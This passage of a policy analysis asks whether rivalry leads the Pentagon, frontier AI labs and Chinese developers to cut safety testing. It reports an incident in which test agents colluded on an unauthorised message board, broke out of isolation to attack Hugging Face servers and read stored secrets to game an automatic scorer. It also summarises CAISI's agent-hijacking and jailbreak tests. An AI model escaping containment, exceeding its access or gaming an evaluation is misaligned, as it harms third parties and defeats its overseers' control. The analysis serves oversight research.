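Hegseth's defenders can argue that slow delivery also kills people. In a speech in November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He was accepting a greater chance of buying something flawed to reduce the chance that troops would go into combat without what they need. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he said war was changing faster than the process to support it. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

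The argument is strongest for defences against drones. Suppose hostile drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and a new jammer would prevent half of those deaths. Six more months of testing would then mean six preventable deaths. Using the jammer at once would be better unless the faults that testing would catch are likely to kill more than six people. On 28 September Hegseth told commanders to make this kind of comparison, weighing the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, his memo allows interim approval when tests point to a low or manageable risk. It also bars a service from repeating a safety review unless something material has changed, but neither rule eliminates testing.

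The tradeoff is different for a weapon meant for a war with China that has not begun. A six-month delay causes no combat deaths in that time, while an accident in training can kill people immediately. Defenders of speed could reply that fielding the weapon helps deter the war. That benefit is harder to estimate than deaths at a base under attack, and it shrinks if China suspects the weapon does not work.

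The Pentagon's other defence is that use in the field is itself a test. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run its new programme for autonomous warfare, wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems are expanded and which are cut. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". Realistic use can expose faults that a laboratory misses, as the Marines under the cardboard box showed.

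Field use reveals less about rare failures, because a fault that appears once in a thousand uses may not show up in a few exercises. Learning from field use also depends on someone independent recording the results. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a single task force as responsible for operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. The same people would then be responsible for both judging whether a system works and deploying it, a conflict of interest that Congress had tried to avoid by setting up a separate testing office.

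Scharre's published views support part of the case for speed, since he sees military competition with China as a contest to adopt AI. But he objects to rushing testing. By that standard, much of Hegseth's directive is sensible, because faster hiring, contracting and data sharing save time without reducing testing.

GAO also disputes that testing and speed are opposed. In its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, GAO (2026) agreed that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly, but proposed requiring mature technologies. A December 2025 GAO report recommended better testing policies to get weapons to troops sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

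### How far the prediction has come true

Hegseth's directive is strong evidence for the early steps in Scharre's chain, stronger than the Osprey or the F-35 provided. A defence secretary believed his country was in a race and told his department to accept more risk because of it.

The evidence is weaker for the next step in the argument, that the push for speed leads to dropped tests. Hegseth cut the testing office before he issued the directive, and he gave other reasons for the cut. GAO's survey found projects that did not follow the responsible-AI tenets, but it did not establish why.

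The record does not link the policy to an accident. Military Times reported that GAO's review of the testing office found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undetected faults, but no confirmed case. The Pentagon opened an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, but NDTV's account does not attribute the strike to AI.

Such an accident has also become harder for outsiders to trace. On 30 July 2026 the testing office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from public view (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). The Pentagon said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a guide to American weaknesses. The concern is plausible, but the reports were also one of the public's main sources on whether weapons work. Earlier that year, officials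 blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 for the first time in more than 20 years.

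## What frontier AI companies did under competition in 2026

Hegseth wants the newest commercial AI models to reach American forces within 30 days of their public release, so any safety shortcuts the companies take will also affect the armed forces. The companies are also a better test of Scharre's causal claim than the Pentagon is, because they have close rivals and publish rules on when they would hold a model back.

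### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, since September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

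Anthropic withdrew it in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It now promises to delay a model in two situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
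- **Every competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all the developers with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it can match or exceed their precautions.

In February, Anthropic set a high bar for a "highly capable" model, defining it as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

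Neither promise covers a careless competitor who is close behind, the situation in which the pressure to cut safeguards is strongest in models of racing states. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic's first promise follows a similar rule.

Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reported that the company told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Here a developer has cited competition as a reason for withdrawing a safety promise, and the Osprey and Uber cases lack that kind of evidence.

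Anthropic withdrew a promise, which is not the same as skipping a test. It loosened its rule in anticipation of a careless rival, writing that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". This fits Scharre's point that expecting a race can be enough to change behaviour. The new policy also added duties, including a risk report every three to six months and review of some reports by outside experts. In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, though this does not commit it to pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps this sentence, and its change log describes the April revisions as mostly clarifications.

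The worked example of two states can be used to check Anthropic's reasoning. In that example, the chance of at least one accident falls from 36% when both sides rush to 20% when one of them stops. Stopping alone puts that side at a disadvantage, but it makes everyone safer. Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on a careful developer at the frontier making its rivals safer, through its research or its example. If the careful developer's own models carried a 5% risk, staying in the race would lower the total risk only if its presence cut the rival's risk from 20% to below about 16%. That is possible, but Anthropic's policy contains no such estimate.

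Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the rules it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release, has included a clause about competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause when it appeared.

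Outsiders can check OpenAI's clause more easily than Anthropic's, because a competitor's release is public and OpenAI has to announce its response. Anthropic's promise lapses when the company stops believing it has a significant lead, and only Anthropic knows when that happens. But OpenAI's test of overall risk could weaken with each use. Once one dangerous system is on the market, a second may seem to add little danger, and a third developer could then make the same argument about its own system.

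A company can also loosen its rules by how it interprets them. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cybersecurity risk, without safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it said the model had not demonstrated. Neither side based its argument on what competitors were doing. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute in July, after other OpenAI models had reportedly operated independently for days.

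### The July 2026 incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI research model.

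The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems. No person had told them to do any of this. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had obtained by cheating.

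OpenAI missed several chances to stop them:

- **Late May:** an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** OpenAI opened a security investigation after agents had knocked out an internal service. It repaired the service and had evaluations running again by 8 July.
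- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack, without knowing who was behind it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, about a week after it had happened. It said so publicly the next day.

### Whether haste caused it

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the failure to how the company trained the model, set up the tests and monitored them. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for getting around obstacles in ways its trainers had not intended. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy, so those agents kept trying.

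OpenAI also ran the agents without the protections it builds into its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that these protections can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it. OpenAI already used automated monitors on many of its training runs to read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it did not use them on these evaluations. It later estimated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

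The post does not name a deadline or a rival as a cause. OpenAI had reasons not to volunteer one, since Alabama's attorney general had sent it a subpoena and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. METR and Redwood could not settle whether a deadline or a rival was a cause, because their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July and excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' thinking, which do not show what the company's managers were thinking.

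Some details are consistent with haste. OpenAI restarted the evaluations within days of the July outage, before the people in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Monitoring also takes computing power that a company could use for training. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20%. A company short of chips has a reason to leave monitors off work it considers low-risk, and competition strengthens that reason.

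Overconfidence explains the same details at least as well. OpenAI was already paying for monitors on other work and believed it had isolated the test agents. The staff who restarted the evaluations did not know what colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI says its procedures for passing on warnings were at fault, and has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Pentagon managers similarly dismissed the Government Accountability Office's findings on cybersecurity in 2018, and their neglect can be explained without a rival.

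The incident also differs from the sequence Scharre describes, in which developers cut testing short and an accident happens after the system is deployed. This accident happened during the kind of adversarial testing he recommends, which OpenAI was running partly to decide which safeguards its models would need. More testing would have exposed more systems to the same agents unless OpenAI also contained and monitored them better.

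OpenAI's competitors had similar failures. Anthropic found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, which the company blamed on a misconfiguration by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office. Competitive pressure could explain these failures, but so could models that had become better at hacking than their testers expected. Every frontier developer has rivals, so these companies can't be compared with one that faces no competition.

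METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reported that these would focus on the motives behind an agent's behaviour and how training produced them. Investigators would learn more about whether companies had rushed if they also asked about test schedules and any decisions to leave monitoring off.

### What the companies paused

Both companies stopped some of their work in the weeks that followed, which is the best evidence against a simple race to the bottom.

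| Announced in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Some work on its next model, Astra | Until it had stronger safeguards |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training |
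| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools | Until it is confident in added safeguards |

OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model under its own framework. The company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and the framework required safeguards to match, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

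The pause in August applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI said it used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued. On 26 August OpenAI said some research was slowly resuming under the new controls. It restarted the largest run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

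OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company had decided to restrict access to those features. OpenAI said the new safeguards came at "great cost". Outside experts estimated that it spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the attack, but that figure excludes any sales or competitive advantage lost because of the delay.

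Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported this on 19 August and added that neither company was stopping altogether. Twelve days later, in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed the halts shown in the table.

OpenAI's pause in September was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that it followed a 20 September incident in which an agent in a training run reached an outside service. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

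The shelved release is harder to reconcile with Scharre's prediction than the August pauses. Boeing went ahead with the 737 MAX despite a pilot's alarming result in its own simulator, whereas OpenAI, if the report is right, gave up a release date after a bad result in its own tests. The August pauses lasted weeks and came after a public accident and under legal scrutiny, when carrying on as usual would also have been damaging. The Osprey programme also became more careful after its crashes, but this did not show that its managers had been careful before them.

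Rivalry can also push companies towards safety. When Anthropic remarked on its guardrails, it was comparing itself with a competitor that had just been embarrassed. In its scaling policy, the company promises a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar, though not necessarily by delaying a model. Companies have more reason to compete on safety when customers and regulators can see who is careful. The Hugging Face attack became public because Hugging Face noticed and disclosed it, whereas the breaches inside OpenAI had gone on for weeks without any public pressure on the company.

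### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between countries

OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so Anthropic's phrase "heightened competition" isn't evidence that rivalry with China weakened its policy. China could still matter, because neither company limits its competitor clauses to American rivals. If a Chinese developer were close behind Anthropic, Anthropic could stop delaying under the first of its two promises, however large its lead over other American companies.

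Several parts of Scharre's argument about states also apply to companies. Companies gain from being early, and they act on what they believe about their rivals. Some of the harm also falls on others, as it did when OpenAI's tests affected Hugging Face, which had no part in them. Anthropic describes the result as a collective action problem and warns in its policy of a "race to the bottom" on safety, the term Scharre uses for states.

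Unlike states, companies can all be subject to rules set by one authority. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. No such body exists for the United States and China. Anthropic acknowledges this difficulty by asking countries to harmonise their rules so that they don't undercut one another.

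The two kinds of rivalry also differ in what outsiders can learn. OpenAI published a technical report and gave transcripts to independent researchers, while the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of test reports from public view in the same summer. Secrecy makes it harder for two governments to verify each other's restraint, and therefore to sustain it. The stakes also differ, since a company that pauses for two weeks may lose customers, whereas a government may think a pause endangers the country. Evidence that companies can withstand short pauses is therefore weak evidence that armed forces would accept them.

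CNAS authors have begun to write about companies as well as states. Egan and her co-authors argued eight months before the Hugging Face attack that AI firms lack the commercial incentive to manage risks to the whole country. The companies' behaviour since then partly supports that argument. OpenAI did bear the cost of pausing, but it had left its monitors off until the damage was done. CNAS's *Sovereign Agents* report starts from that summer's escapes. They are strong evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence that competition was the cause.

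## Whether China is more likely to cut corners

Some CNAS authors had argued since 2023 that the worst AI accident would more probably start in China, but the AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026 belonged to American companies. Scharre wrote in *Killer Apps* that any government that fears falling behind, not just China's, faces pressure to cut corners on safety. An April 2022 CNAS commentary called on both the United States and China to guard against AI accidents. If China takes greater risks whatever the United States does, Washington has less influence over the danger than Scharre's argument implies.

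### The argument from past disasters

In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), CNAS researchers Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued that China is more likely to cut corners. They began with Chernobyl, where a flawed reactor and a series of operators' mistakes caused the worst nuclear accident of the Cold War while most people worried about missiles. They feared AI could cause a similar disaster, such as a new pathogen or a cyberattack that spreads far beyond its target, as Russia's NotPetya attack on Ukraine did in 2017.

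Drexel and Kelley blame Chinese politics for the extra danger. Censors keep disasters out of the news, so the public forgets them and can't press for reform. Drexel and Kelley call this "disaster amnesia". After two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou in 2011, officials announced reforms and buried the wreckage. Business owners who are rarely held accountable for their mistakes also have less reason to be careful.

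Officials also hide bad news from their superiors to protect their careers. In the 1990s at least a million people caught HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the reports, and many of them were promoted. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. Seven million people had left Wuhan by the time the government acknowledged, on 20 January 2020, that Covid could spread between people.

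The last part of the argument is about Chinese leaders pushing for fast results. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, which forced farmers into collectives and drove up steel production, led to a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people. In 1996, during a rush to enter the commercial satellite business, a Chinese rocket crashed into a town. Drexel and Kelley see the same impatience in the Chinese government's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

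These cases are good evidence that Chinese officials make a disaster worse once it has begun, but weaker evidence that disasters begin more often in China, because Drexel and Kelley don't compare accident rates between countries. A similar list for the United States could include the Challenger explosion, the Osprey and the 737 MAX. The Great Leap Forward was also an economic policy that leaders imposed by force, which is quite different from an engineering team skipping a test.

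A scholar interviewed by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, has set out to investigate the claim that AI accidents are most dangerous in China. The scholar traces the claim to the belief that democratic institutions, a free press and civil society make risky industries safer, and to the examples of Chernobyl and Bhopal. But the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal happened in India, a democracy, at a plant run by a subsidiary of an American company. Poverty and weak regulation may explain such accidents just as well as dictatorship does.

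Drexel and Kelley also cite a survey published in 2022, in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. But the survey measured public opinion, and the public does not decide how long engineers test a system. Drexel and Kelley also contrast China with Silicon Valley and the US government, which had spent years turning against the motto "move fast and break things". That contrast has faded since Hegseth told the US armed forces that "speed wins".

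### What the CNAS authors recommended

Drexel and Kelley wanted industry and government to restrict China's access to AI research that is easy to turn into weapons, and American diplomats to promote global safety standards. They suggested that the United States monitor advanced AI laboratories abroad for safety problems, as it already does with Chinese biology laboratories and nuclear reactors, and prepare for accidents that cross borders. They told American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work, since the country that pioneers a technology runs a high risk of damaging failures.

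Drexel repeated the claim about China with a colleague, Caleb Withers, in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024). They called the "outsized likelihood" of an AI catastrophe starting in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the subject, and advised Washington to make the United States more resilient to catastrophes that begin abroad. They acknowledged that current AI systems had not yet obviously changed the risk of catastrophe much in any one field.

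In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel put more emphasis on competition. He named three ways the United States and China shape catastrophic risk: agreements between governments, international industry forums, and each country's own safety culture. He judged that China's poor safety culture was probably the greatest source of danger, despite its regulations. He concluded that the United States might do more good by getting other countries to use American AI than by seeking limited agreements with Beijing. He also thought Washington's talk of existential risk had backfired, because developing countries suspected that safety rules would hold them back and China had encouraged the suspicion.

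Drexel therefore advised the United States to widen its lead in computing power, data, talent and institutions, speak less about risks abroad, and pursue AI safety diplomacy more discreetly. He rated the chance of cooperation with China on catastrophic risks as medium-low, which was still the highest rating among the four fields he studied, ahead of the norms of war, genetic engineering and state use of AI.

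Exporting American AI would help prevent some accidents in the countries that import it. For example, an Indonesian power company's grid is safer if the company runs an American model that resists attack better than a Chinese one. The exports would do nothing to stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of an agent or a Chinese military unit from fielding a bad targeting system, and those accidents are closer to what the 2023 essay warned of.

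Critics think that such arguments weaken safety in the United States. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the 2023 essay among works that treat rapid AI adoption as a mark of American superiority over China, a view the critics blame for the abandonment of safety thresholds dating from the nuclear age. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Drexel and Kelley, who asked for more safety work at home, but it is fairer as an objection to Drexel's later advice to focus less on risks.

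The claim about China's armed forces is older. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, predicted that China and Russia would test military AI less rigorously than the United States. Its vice-chair, Robert Work, was a former chief executive of CNAS. Nobody outside the Chinese military has published test plans or accident records that could be used to check the prediction.

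### Tests of Chinese models

American officials have measured how models released by Chinese companies behave, which is a narrower question than whether China is more likely to cut corners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, published an evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

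One CAISI test covered agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, documents or web pages that an AI agent reads as it works. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. With it, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

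The figure of 12 is a ratio and does not show how often either group failed. If the American agents obeyed the attacker once in 100 attempts, DeepSeek's obeyed 12 times, and if they obeyed five times, DeepSeek's obeyed 60. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the work as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI dominates, which is a reason to want independent tests. Other researchers can run them because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

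CAISI tested finished products but did not look at how DeepSeek made them. A company may release an insecure model because it rushed, because it lacks money or expertise, or because its customers and regulators don't ask for security. Of these, the behaviour Scharre describes is rushing.

Chinese models have also changed since then:

| Model | CAISI's results published | What CAISI found on safety or security |
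|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | September 2025 | 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow hidden malicious instructions |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Heavy political censorship in Chinese, little in English; no hijacking results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | None; the evaluation covered ability and cost |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | No successful hijacking with publicly known attacks; weak biology safeguards |
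| Kimi K3 | 2026 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber work |

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers picked the best of 31 public hijacking attacks for each model and scenario, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When they used software to invent new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), but not as long as the closed American ones.

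GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were patchier. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on either kind of safety. CAISI reported a similar result on hacking from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a model made by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

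Part of the gap comes from the decision to publish weights. CAISI ran the American models with their makers' filters and the Chinese models without any, as someone who downloads them would. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove its refusals. Publishing weights may be reckless when a model can help with biological weapons, but American companies publish weights too, as with gpt-oss.

Being behind may account for some of the rest, since CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. But more capable models aren't always more secure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. Every model failed at least once, and some failed far more often than others, with no consistent link to capability. Developers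 at the same level can evidently put very different amounts of work into security.

### What Chinese rules check

Chinese law requires more of companies before release than American federal law does. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 risks to test for, starting with political content, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive uses. The company must show that its model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse.

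The rules do not cover military systems or systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so a similar attack at a Chinese company would have come before any of these checks.

Drexel and Kelley argued in 2023 that much of Beijing's AI legislation aims only to keep companies obedient and able to compete with Western ones. CAISI's later tests partly support them. When CAISI questioned Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. Moonshot evidently took the most care with the answers Chinese regulators would check.

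The same result can be read in Beijing's favour. If Chinese companies reliably pass the state's censorship tests, the state could choose to add tests of whether their models help with biological weapons or escape supervision, and the companies would probably pass those too.

There are signs of interest in AI safety in China. Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a significant shift over two years in how China's AI community thinks and talks about safety. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary commitments to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to invest in safety research. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, and the model was not secure despite the company's commitment.

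In February 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing bodies meant as the counterpart of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. It cannot block the release of an AI model. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) warned that it faced substantial challenges at home as well as geopolitical tension.

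The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute, does test AI models for danger. In July 2025 it evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, it put one model in its safest category, three at low risk and nine at medium risk. The other two presumably did worse. CAICT anonymised most of its results, so customers could not use them to choose a safer product and the companies faced little public pressure to improve. Drexel and Kelley described roughly this mechanism, which appears here even in a body that is trying to measure the problem. CAICT announced another round in 2026 and sought companies to take part.

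In June 2026 Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, published a proposal from a deputy director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. He wanted leading companies to publish safety reports disclosing what their models can do, along with outside testers, spot checks by regulators and compulsory registration of major models, with stricter thresholds for those that could help make biological weapons or wreck infrastructure. He wrote that regulation should move from reviewing content to authorising capabilities, and he warned of a "Chernobyl moment" for AI. Drexel and Kelley had made the same comparison when criticising Beijing. The proposal was an opinion article rather than policy, and it suggests that China did not yet have these checks. But it shows that a Chinese official institution was willing to have the weakness discussed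 in public.

### What American restraint would achieve

In the worked example of two states, the value of American testing depends on whether China's risk-taking is fixed. If China would rush whatever the United States did, testing would leave the United States 10 points worse off than if both rushed, and would remove only American accidents. If China would copy the United States, testing would leave the United States 40 points better off. If Washington doesn't know how China would respond, testing is the better choice on average as long as it sees more than a 20% chance that China would follow.

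In this example, a more accident-prone China slightly strengthens the case for restraint. If the accident risk from a rushed Chinese system rises from 20% to 30% and the American figure stays the same, the United States gets 0 points if both rush, 50 if both test, and −10 if it tests alone. Testing is then the better choice if the chance that China would follow is above 17%. The added risk still gives the United States no reason to cut its own tests, but it makes persuading China to stop rushing more valuable.

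As in the repeated version of the example, China has a reason to match American restraint only if it cares about later rounds. Both countries also keep their military testing secret, so even a Chinese government that wanted to match that restraint might not know the US was holding back.

Drexel and Kelley themselves raise a third possibility, that ambitious challengers usually accept far more risk than established leaders. If China cuts corners because it is behind, neither American haste nor American caution changes its behaviour much. Drexel's later advice to widen the American lead would then keep China behind and taking risks, unless the lead became so large that China stopped trying to catch up. Export controls, the US rules that limit which AI chips China may buy, have the same problem. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Joe suggested that restricting chips might make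 a disaster less likely. It could, by leaving China with weaker systems, but it also gives Chinese developers a reason to save computing power by skipping safety work.

### Evidence that would separate a reaction from a habit

The older disasters suggest that habit, more than competition, leads China to cut corners. The officials who hid the HIV epidemic were not racing a foreign rival, and the same reasons for silence would apply to an AI accident even if China had no competitors. Other episodes suggest that Beijing responds to pressure. He Jiankui won praise in China when he announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but foreign outrage led the government to turn against him, and he went to prison. In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch, Beijing imposed its pre-release checks even though Chinese companies were behind. A government that thought only of the race would have left them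 alone.

Better evidence could come from comparing developers in similar positions. CAISI mostly compared Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones. If European and American open-weight models of the same age and ability proved just as easy to hijack, the weakness would come from being behind and publishing weights, and the Chinese political system would explain little. If the Chinese models were still clearly worse, CNAS's explanation would be better supported.

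Researchers could also run the same attacks on every generation of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and compare the results with the dates of American releases. If security dropped whenever an American company pulled ahead, that would suggest the Chinese companies were reacting to competition, whereas poor security regardless of the gap would suggest a habit. GLM-5.2 is slight evidence against a habit, because it is a Chinese model that resisted known attacks within a year of DeepSeek's bad result, but one model from a different company is weak evidence of a trend.

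The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 were probably too short to show whether Chinese developers test less because American companies move fast. A Chinese developer reacting to American speed might have used the time to test for longer, but a company eight months behind gains little relief from a two-week pause and might as easily use it to catch up. Hegseth's order of January 2026 is a larger change, and it is public. The Chinese military publishes some of its procurement notices, so analysts could check whether those for AI systems required less testing after January than before.

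## How CNAS authors justify competing while warning against a race

Scharre warns that fear of falling behind makes governments careless, while Drexel advises the United States to widen its lead over China. Scharre's warning is a reason to doubt Drexel's advice, because a country that pulls ahead can frighten its rival into rushing. Between 2021 and 2026, CNAS authors gave five arguments for competing despite this danger. The arguments concern different systems and risks, and some are much stronger than others.

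### The comparison with nuclear weapons

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre compares AI with space, cyberspace and nuclear weapons, where the dangers of competition do not require the United States to disarm on its own. He concludes that the country should keep adopting military AI and try to influence how everyone competes, so that other states at least keep the risks in mind.

He suggested three ways to do this. States should test their own systems properly and keep their commanders in control of them. They should encourage others to do the same by revealing how they test and by sending what he called costly signals, such as paying for safety research and test facilities. They should also seek agreements, such as joint declarations and codes of conduct, although he saw no guarantee that Russia or China would cooperate in good faith.

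Few of Scharre's critics think a country must leave a competition because it is dangerous, which is the view his nuclear comparison rebuts. They disagree with governments about how fast to go and how much risk to accept, and the comparison doesn't settle either question. His standard for the right approach is also loose. His example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose report of more than 700 pages made sweeping recommendations for American competitiveness and gave one chapter to autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in war.

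Nuclear weapons are also easier to limit than AI. The two superpowers could agree on limits for missile launchers because each could count the other's from satellites. Scharre notes that nobody can easily count AI systems. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back also gains little from building more warheads, so it has a reason to stop. Nobody has identified a similar stopping point for AI, which makes the competition harder to leave, as Scharre argues, but also harder to shape.

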